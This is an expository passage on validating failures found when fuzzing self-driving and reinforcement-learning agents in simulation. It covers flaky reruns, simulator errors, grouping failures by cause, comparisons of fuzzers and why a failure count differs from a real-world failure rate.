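Even a failure that a better policy would have avoided may not recur. Before reporting it as a defect, a tester has to rerun the scenario, rule out the simulator as the cause, and check whether the same fault has already caused other failures.

### Repeating a failing run

Many simulators can give different results when they run the same scenario again, even with the same random seed. The seed is the number from which a simulator derives its random choices, so reusing it should in principle reproduce the result. *Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions* (2026) cites Amini et al. and Osikowicz et al., who both found considerable randomness in commonly used simulators. Possible sources include the physics calculations, the rendering of camera images, and programs that run in parallel and may finish in a different order each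 time.

A test is flaky if it sometimes passes and sometimes fails although nothing has changed. *Detecting and Mitigating Flakiness in REST API Fuzzing* (2026) reports that Osikowicz and colleagues found about a third of the driving scenarios they ran in CARLA to be potentially flaky. *Machine Learning-based Test Selection for Simulation-based Testing of Self-driving Cars Software* (2022) reports only 1% to 5% in its experiments, depending on how a failing test was defined. The definition matters because a small disturbance can change the result of a run that ends close to a threshold.

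A small disturbance can change the verdict for the braking car from the earlier examples. With the obstacle 37 m ahead, the car stops 1.4 m short. If the simulator delivers the first picture of the obstacle a tenth of a second late, the car travels another 1.5 m before the brakes act and hits the obstacle at 1 m/s. With the obstacle at 40 m, the same delay doesn't change the verdict. Fuzzers steer towards near misses, so their runs are probably flakier than ordinary ones.

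Testers can't switch off all of this randomness. CARLA chooses at random which way other vehicles turn at a junction, and the researchers who replicated the MDPFuzz experiments knew of no way to control these turns. If the agent's policy is stochastic, its actions are random too.

If a scenario fails with probability p in each run, the chance of seeing no failure in n independent runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. For p = 10% and n = 30, this is 0.9³⁰, or about 4%. After 30 runs without a failure, a tester therefore still can't rule out a failure rate just under 10% at 95% confidence. Ruling out a rate of 1% takes about 300 runs without a failure. Kang and colleagues' random tests in CARLA took roughly 18 seconds each, and at that pace 300 runs of one scenario would take an hour and a half.

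Rerunning a failing scenario only once or twice can be just as misleading. Suppose a fuzzer runs 1,000 scenarios once each, and the car has a 1% chance of failing each run. The fuzzer will report about ten failures. If the tester reruns each of those ten scenarios once, there is about a 90% chance that none fails again. Deleting the ten failures would then remove the only evidence of a fault that affects every scenario.

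The usual remedy for flaky tests is to discard them, and *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) notes that researchers have proposed very few alternatives for simulation-based testing. Discarding is reasonable when the simulator causes the variation, since a flaky test does not necessarily reveal a bug in the system, as *SensoDat* (2024) points out. But it can throw away evidence of a real fault when the variation comes from the driving software, for example because it sometimes brakes late. Recording the result as "failed in 3 of 20 runs" keeps the information in both cases, although the estimate is imprecise with so few runs, with a 95% confidence interval of 3% to 38% for the true failure rate.

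### When the simulator is wrong

Repeating a test can't expose a simulator error that happens every time. If the simulator applies the steering incorrectly, the car will leave the road in all 30 runs, and the failure will look reliable. Kim and colleagues, who developed DriveFuzz, found three such bugs in CARLA while looking for bugs in driving systems. The collision check can also be wrong, and *ICSFuzz* (2024) is about this kind of bug in driving simulators.

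Map data are another source of doubtful failures. *SafePlanner* (Kim, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested the planning layer of Apollo 7.0 and found 50 runs in which the car could not reach a lane it needed for its destination. Apollo allows a lane change only if the distance between the centres of the two lanes is at most their average width plus 0.3 m. In the case the paper describes, the map gave both lanes a width of 3.5 m, so the limit was 3.8 m, but the measured distance was 3.88 m.

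Adjoining lanes 3.5 m wide should have centres 3.5 m apart, so the map's measurements are inconsistent. Kim, Han and colleagues nevertheless count the case as a defect, which they class as a configuration error, and object that Apollo did not tell the driver that it couldn't change lanes. That objection holds on any map, but the failures themselves might not occur on a map with consistent measurements, so they are poor evidence of how Apollo would behave elsewhere.

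A tester can look for simulator errors by running the scenario in a second simulator. *Simulator Ensembles* explains that a result should be more reliable when two simulators agree on it. *SimFusion* (Sorokin, Dinler and colleagues, 2026) measured how often two simulators agree by running 592 scenarios once in a detailed simulator, either CARLA or BeamNG.tech, and once in a simplified one. The simplified simulators are faster because they use a simpler model of how the car moves and typically give the driving system exact positions instead of sensor data.

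The simulators agreed on 78.5% of the scenarios for Autoware Mini, a compact version of Autoware, and on 62.3% for the motion planner FrenetiX. In almost all of these cases, both simulators reported a pass. Both reported a failure in only 1.7% of all scenarios, or about 4% to 7% of those in which at least one reported a failure.

It is unclear whether the simplified simulators more often missed failures or raised false alarms. Sorokin and colleagues write that missed failures were more common, but their published precision and recall imply the opposite.

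Some disagreement was inevitable, because a simulator that supplies exact positions can't reveal a perception error and because the failure checks had sharp thresholds. In one test of emergency braking, a run failed if the car came within 1 m of a pedestrian while still moving, so a difference of a few centimetres between two brake models could change the result.

Keeping only the failures that both simulators reported would therefore have discarded nearly all of them. Sorokin and colleagues instead train a classifier to predict, from a scenario's parameters, whether the two simulators will agree. They run the scenario in the fast simulator if the predicted probability of agreement is above 0.8, and in the detailed one otherwise. They then rerun in the detailed simulator every scenario that failed in the fast one.

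In three hours of emergency-braking tests, this method found an average of 247 failures that occurred in CARLA. A search that used only CARLA found 76, and one that used only the simplified simulator found 17. Sorokin and colleagues also reran a sample of emergency-braking scenarios that had passed in the simplified simulator, and 20% failed in CARLA.

These figures are based on using the detailed simulator as ground truth. Both driving systems also run on research cars, but Sorokin and colleagues compared simulators only with each other. Evidence from physical vehicles is scarcer and comes mostly from drones. *SensoDat* mentions that drones behaved differently in reality and in simulation. In the experiments described earlier, Chambers and colleagues reproduced four of six simulated failure cases on a real drone. Practitioners at the car company in *From Research to Practice* rated the credibility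 of simulation 4.2 out of 5 for importance and urgency, third among their 12 open questions, though only five people voted.

### One defect, many failures

The braking car hits any obstacle up to 35.6 m ahead, but braking harder would prevent the collision if the obstacle is at least 26.3 m away. A fuzzer that moves the obstacle between these distances in 10 cm steps can find 94 avoidable collisions. They all have the same cause, and one change to the software would remove them.

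Kang and colleagues would count these as 94 "unique crashes", because they treat two failures as distinct if either the starting state or the trajectory differs. They argue that a car may hit the same obstacle from two slightly different positions for different reasons, once because it misjudged the situation and once because it reacted slowly. That is possible, but their definition separates the two failures even when the cause is the same, so it removes little besides exact repeats.

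Other researchers group failures more coarsely:

| Two failures count as one if they share | What the tester needs | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| a starting state and a trajectory | a recording of each run | counts one fault many times |
| a cluster of similar runs | a measure of similarity | the number of clusters depends on the measure |
| a causal pattern | a model of what led to the violation | describes the traffic, not the faulty code |
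| a root cause | logs, source code and time | rests on human judgement |

SafePlanner shows how much grouping failures by root cause can reduce a count. Its checks cover collisions, cars that stop moving, and failed missions, such as not reaching the destination in time or not completing an emergency stop. SafePlanner reported 520 hazardous behaviours in 20,635 tests. Kim, Han and colleagues first sorted these into 156 cases by features of the recording, including which check had fired, Apollo's error messages and whether Apollo had changed its route. They then looked for the part of the planner responsible and identified 15 root causes.

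Failed turns at junctions accounted for 88 of the failures. Collisions with a stopped vehicle accounted for two, the fewest of any cause, so ranking faults by the number of failing runs would put this one last. Apollo detected the stopped vehicle reliably from about 20 m away and needed only about 6.5 m to stop at its maximum deceleration of 6 m/s², but its planner, which smooths the path for passenger comfort, never braked that hard.

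Kim, Han and colleagues patched four of the causes, and saw the failures disappear without side effects. The four causes they list as fixable had produced 186 of the 520 hazardous behaviours. When one patch removes a whole group of failures, that is strong evidence that they share a cause. For the other 11 causes, the grouping depends on the researchers' reading of the logs, and some groups may contain more than one fault. The first group, for example, combines collisions and standstills that occurred while Apollo was borrowing a neighbouring lane.

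*Towards Automated Driving Violation Cause Analysis in Scenario-Based Testing* (2024) describes a tool that automates part of this work, also for Apollo 7.0. It can replace a component with an ideal version, such as a perception layer that receives the true positions from the simulator. If the violation then disappears, perception is the likely cause. To test the tool, its developers needed bugs with known fixes. They knew of no such collection for driving systems, so they searched 9,711 merged code changes for fixes to driving violations and looked for scenarios that could reproduce those violations. Such a collection is also needed to measure how often manual grouping is right.

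### Grouping by causal pattern

Causal-Fuzzer, the fuzzer from *Causality-aware Safety Testing for Autonomous Driving Systems*, groups violations without looking at the code. It divides the area around the ego vehicle into 32 cells and notes at each moment which cells contain another vehicle, which of five actions the ego vehicle is taking, and whether a violation has occurred. It then fits a linear model to these data,

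X = WX + E,

where X contains the recorded variables, W the strength of each variable's direct effect on every other, and E random noise. Every non-zero entry in W is a causal link. Two violations count as the same if they have the same combination of links from the surrounding traffic and the car's actions to the violation.

In one example, the ego vehicle has one vehicle to its front right and another to its rear right. The ego vehicle accelerates, and one of the other two collides with it. The links run from the two occupied cells and from the acceleration to the collision.

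The researchers tested Apollo in four road situations, with two ten-hour runs per situation. The table gives the averages. DoppelTest is a fuzzer that puts several copies of the same driving system on the road together.

| Fuzzer | Violations | Distinct causal patterns | Violations per pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random testing | 7.5 | 5.6 | 1.3 |
| AV-Fuzzer | 36.4 | 6.8 | 5.4 |
| DoppelTest | 42.4 | 5.5 | 7.7 |
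| Causal-Fuzzer | 98.4 | 12.9 | 7.6 |

DoppelTest found almost six times as many violations as random testing but no more patterns. Causal-Fuzzer found the most violations and the most patterns, but its search rewards new links of the kind counted in the second column, which gives it an advantage there. The results table shows that 98.4 is a simple count of violations, although the paper's abstract presents it as a measure of their diversity.

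A causal pattern also does little to identify the fault in the software. A car might accelerate between two vehicles because perception missed one of them or because the planner misjudged the gap, and either failure would produce the same pattern.

### Does a new failure have the old cause?

Developers often want to vary a known failure to check whether a repair works in more than one scenario. Cao and colleagues built Bug2Scenario for this. A language model uses a recording of the failure to draft an explanation of its mechanism, such as a vehicle blocking the ego vehicle's route and a planner that neither slows down nor steers around it. The model then proposes changes to the weather, the route or the other road users that should leave the mechanism intact, and fixed rules turn the proposals into scenarios that DriveFuzz can run.

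Cao and colleagues took their failures from 1,000 DriveFuzz runs, 169 of which triggered at least one check. Before using these failures, they reviewed all 169 by hand. In 13 cases, the violations they saw differed from the ones DriveFuzz had recorded, and they marked another 19 cases as uncertain. DriveFuzz may therefore have recorded the wrong violation in up to 19% of failing runs.

The researchers chose 30 of the failures and had six language models produce variants of them. In a set of 180 variants, 94 triggered a check. Two doctoral students compared the variants' videos and recordings with the original failures. They confirmed the same mechanism in 65 variants, classed 34 as partial or borderline, and rejected 81. So almost a third of the variants that triggered a check did not clearly fail for the original reason.

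Failures that triggered more than one check were much harder to reproduce. When the original failure had triggered one check, 62.5% of the variants kept its mechanism, compared with 25% for two checks and 5.6% for three. If a car runs a red light, leaves its lane and then hits something, a change to any of these events may prevent the ones that follow.

The models produced 65 confirmed variants out of 180 when they were given the mechanism of the violation, and 53 when they were given only a summary of the scene and the violation's label. The difference is not statistically significant (p = 0.104). It becomes significant only if borderline cases count as successes (99 against 80, p = 0.011).

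Many of the 360 variants that Bug2Scenario generated gave no clear result. Only 19 reached the goal without a failure. Another 143 left incomplete records with no violation, and 20 hung or stopped because the simulator couldn't place a road user. A tester who counted every run without a reported violation as a pass would have passed most of these inconclusive runs.

### Comparing fuzzers by what they find

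Researchers usually judge a fuzzer by the number of failures it finds in a fixed time. Kang and colleagues compared six methods in this way, with five 12-hour campaigns per method in each environment, and also sorted the failures into clusters. For each run, they compressed the recorded positions and movements into a few numbers and let an algorithm group similar runs. These are the averages for the driving agent in CARLA, after the check with a validation policy described earlier:

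| Method | Tests | Failures | Share of tests | Behaviour clusters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random testing | 2,377 | 157 | 6.6% | 6.2 |
| MDPFuzz (updated version) | 1,909 | 291 | 15.2% | 2.0 |
| CureFuzz | 2,217 | 140 | 6.3% | 7.4 |
| G-Model, which generates unusual situations | 2,380 | 188 | 7.9% | 10.4 |
| SeqDivFuzz, which cuts short runs that resemble earlier ones | 2,067 | 77 | 3.8% | 8.4 |
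| QDFuzz, which searches for varied behaviour | 2,175 | 195 | 9.0% | 4.2 |

MDPFuzz found the most failures but the fewest kinds of behaviour. SeqDivFuzz found about a quarter as many failures, in four times as many behaviour clusters. MDPFuzz's result is to be expected, because it keeps altering starting states that have already proved troublesome and so tends to find similar failures.

MDPFuzz's total varied widely between campaigns, with a standard deviation of about 160, so the average of 291 has a standard error of about 72. Random testing's total varied by only about 7. The figure of two clusters is also uncertain. Kang and colleagues chose the number of clusters with a score that is defined only for two or more, and no average in their comparison is below two, so MDPFuzz's failures may all have been of one kind.

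In a small check of whether clusters correspond to causes, two of the walking robot's runs from one cluster ended in forward falls after the robot became unstable at low speed, and two from another ended in backward falls. This is encouraging, but four runs can't show that clusters correspond to causes in general, or that they would for cars.

The number of failures found can also depend more on the fuzzer's design than on the agent's weakness. CureFuzz found exactly 1,000 failures of the walking robot in every campaign, and each campaign began with 1,000 starting states. Kang and colleagues explain that CureFuzz discards starting states aggressively and ran out of them within eight hours. Because the two totals match, CureFuzz seems to have counted one failure per starting state, which would have limited it to 1,000.

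Finding more failures also does not necessarily make retraining more effective. Kang and colleagues retrained the walking robot on the failures from each method and then fuzzed it again. After retraining on SeqDivFuzz's 85 failures, random testing found 17.5% fewer failures than before. After retraining on MDPFuzz's 8,952 failures, it found 10.7% fewer. After retraining on CureFuzz's failures, it found 48% more.

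An agent can get worse even when a testing campaign finds fewer failures. After a robot was retrained on the failures from random testing, a new random campaign found 4,044 failures, down 8% from 4,399. But the robot's failure rate on a fixed set of 1,000 random tests rose from 1.6% to 2.6%.

### What the MDPFuzz replication changed

Bugs in a fuzzer's code can also make a violation count wrong. *Policy Testing with MDPFuzz (Replicability Study)* found serious bugs in the published code of MDPFuzz. In the navigation task with three agents, the fuzzer was meant to store the starting state of each run, but it stored a reference to a state that changed as the run went on. It therefore collected final states, some of them failures, and started new tests from them. These tests were very short, and the repaired fuzzer completed fewer than half as many in the same time. The study concludes that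 the bug was probably present during the original experiments, which casts doubt on the failure count that Pang and colleagues reported for this task.

For the walking robot, about 20% of the mutations left the starting state unchanged. The code also lacked most of the simpler fuzzer that Pang and colleagues had compared theirs with to measure the benefit of their novelty model. The replicators suspect that the original comparison ran the simpler fuzzer with the novelty calculations switched on but unused, which would have slowed it down.

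With the repaired code and equal time, the simpler fuzzer found more failures in three of the four environments, all except CARLA. The replicators then wrote both fuzzers from scratch and gave each 5,000 tests instead of a fixed number of hours, so that speed no longer mattered. The simpler fuzzer found at least as many failures as the other in all seven environments tested, including 33% more in CARLA and 175% more for the aircraft controller ACAS Xu. Equal time shows which fuzzer finds more failures on a given computer, while equal numbers of tests show which one chooses its tests better.

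### Different measures of diversity

If raw totals mislead, researchers can instead count different kinds of failure. The same four researchers tried this in *Testing for Fault Diversity in Reinforcement Learning* (Mazouni, Spieker and colleagues, 2024). They describe each run by two numbers, which place it in one of 2,500 boxes on a grid. For a spacecraft landing on the Moon, the numbers are its horizontal position and vertical speed when it first touches the ground. One of their methods, MAP-Elites, keeps the run with the lowest reward in each box and mutates those runs further.

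In the landing task, MAP-Elites filled 189% more boxes with failures than random testing did. But Mazouni and colleagues also found that the final states of failing runs were up to 30% less varied for the methods that search for diversity than for random testing. They attribute this to the spacecraft first touching down in many different places and then sliding into the same edge of the landscape. The number of distinct failures therefore depends on which moment of the run the tester looks at.

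The choice of description also affects how many failures a search finds. For the walking robot, Mazouni and colleagues tried four descriptions, each a pair of numbers based on features such as the distance covered, the angle of the body and the force on the joints. Novelty Search, which looks for new behaviour and ignores reward, found 90% more failures than random testing with one pair and about 20% fewer with another. MAP-Elites was more consistent and found more failures than random testing with all four pairs.

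In Sorokin and colleagues' emergency-braking tests, too, the search that found more failures found less variety. A search that used a statistical model to predict results found 164 failures on average, more than twice as many as the search that used only CARLA. Its failures fell into 11% of the known clusters, compared with 60% for the CARLA-only search.

### Why a failure count is not a failure rate

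In Kang and colleagues' comparison, the same driving agent failed between 3.8% and 15.2% of its tests, depending on which fuzzer chose them. None of these percentages is the agent's failure rate on a road. That rate is a sum over all situations:

failure rate = Σ (how often the situation occurs) × (how often the car fails in it).

A fuzzer changes how often each situation occurs. Suppose a car fails in 20% of sudden cut-ins and in 0.01% of all other situations, and that one situation in 1,000 on the road is a sudden cut-in. Its failure rate on the road is 0.001 × 20% + 0.999 × 0.01%, or about 0.03%. If a fuzzer learns to make half its tests cut-ins, the same car running the same software fails in about 10% of all tests, more than 300 times as often.

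Random testing doesn't solve the problem, because it draws starting positions, weather and traffic from ranges the tester sets and may select storms as often as clear days.

In the example, a tester could correct the result by giving each cut-in a weight of 0.001 / 0.5 = 0.002 and each other test a weight of 0.999 / 0.5, or about 2. This requires knowing how often each situation occurs on the road and how likely the fuzzer was to generate it. Testers normally know neither for a scenario with dozens of parameters, produced by a long series of mutations.

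Methods that estimate a failure probability start from real traffic. *From Research to Practice* describes one that learns from recorded driving how likely different scenarios are, then applies subset simulation, which breaks a rare event into a series of more common ones. If one scenario in ten is mildly risky, one in ten of those is seriously risky, and one in ten of those ends in a collision, the probability of a collision is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or one in 1,000. The tester can estimate each of these probabilities from a few hundred runs. Practitioners at a car company said they already use similar techniques, but that the number of parameters in a realistic scenario is a major limitation.
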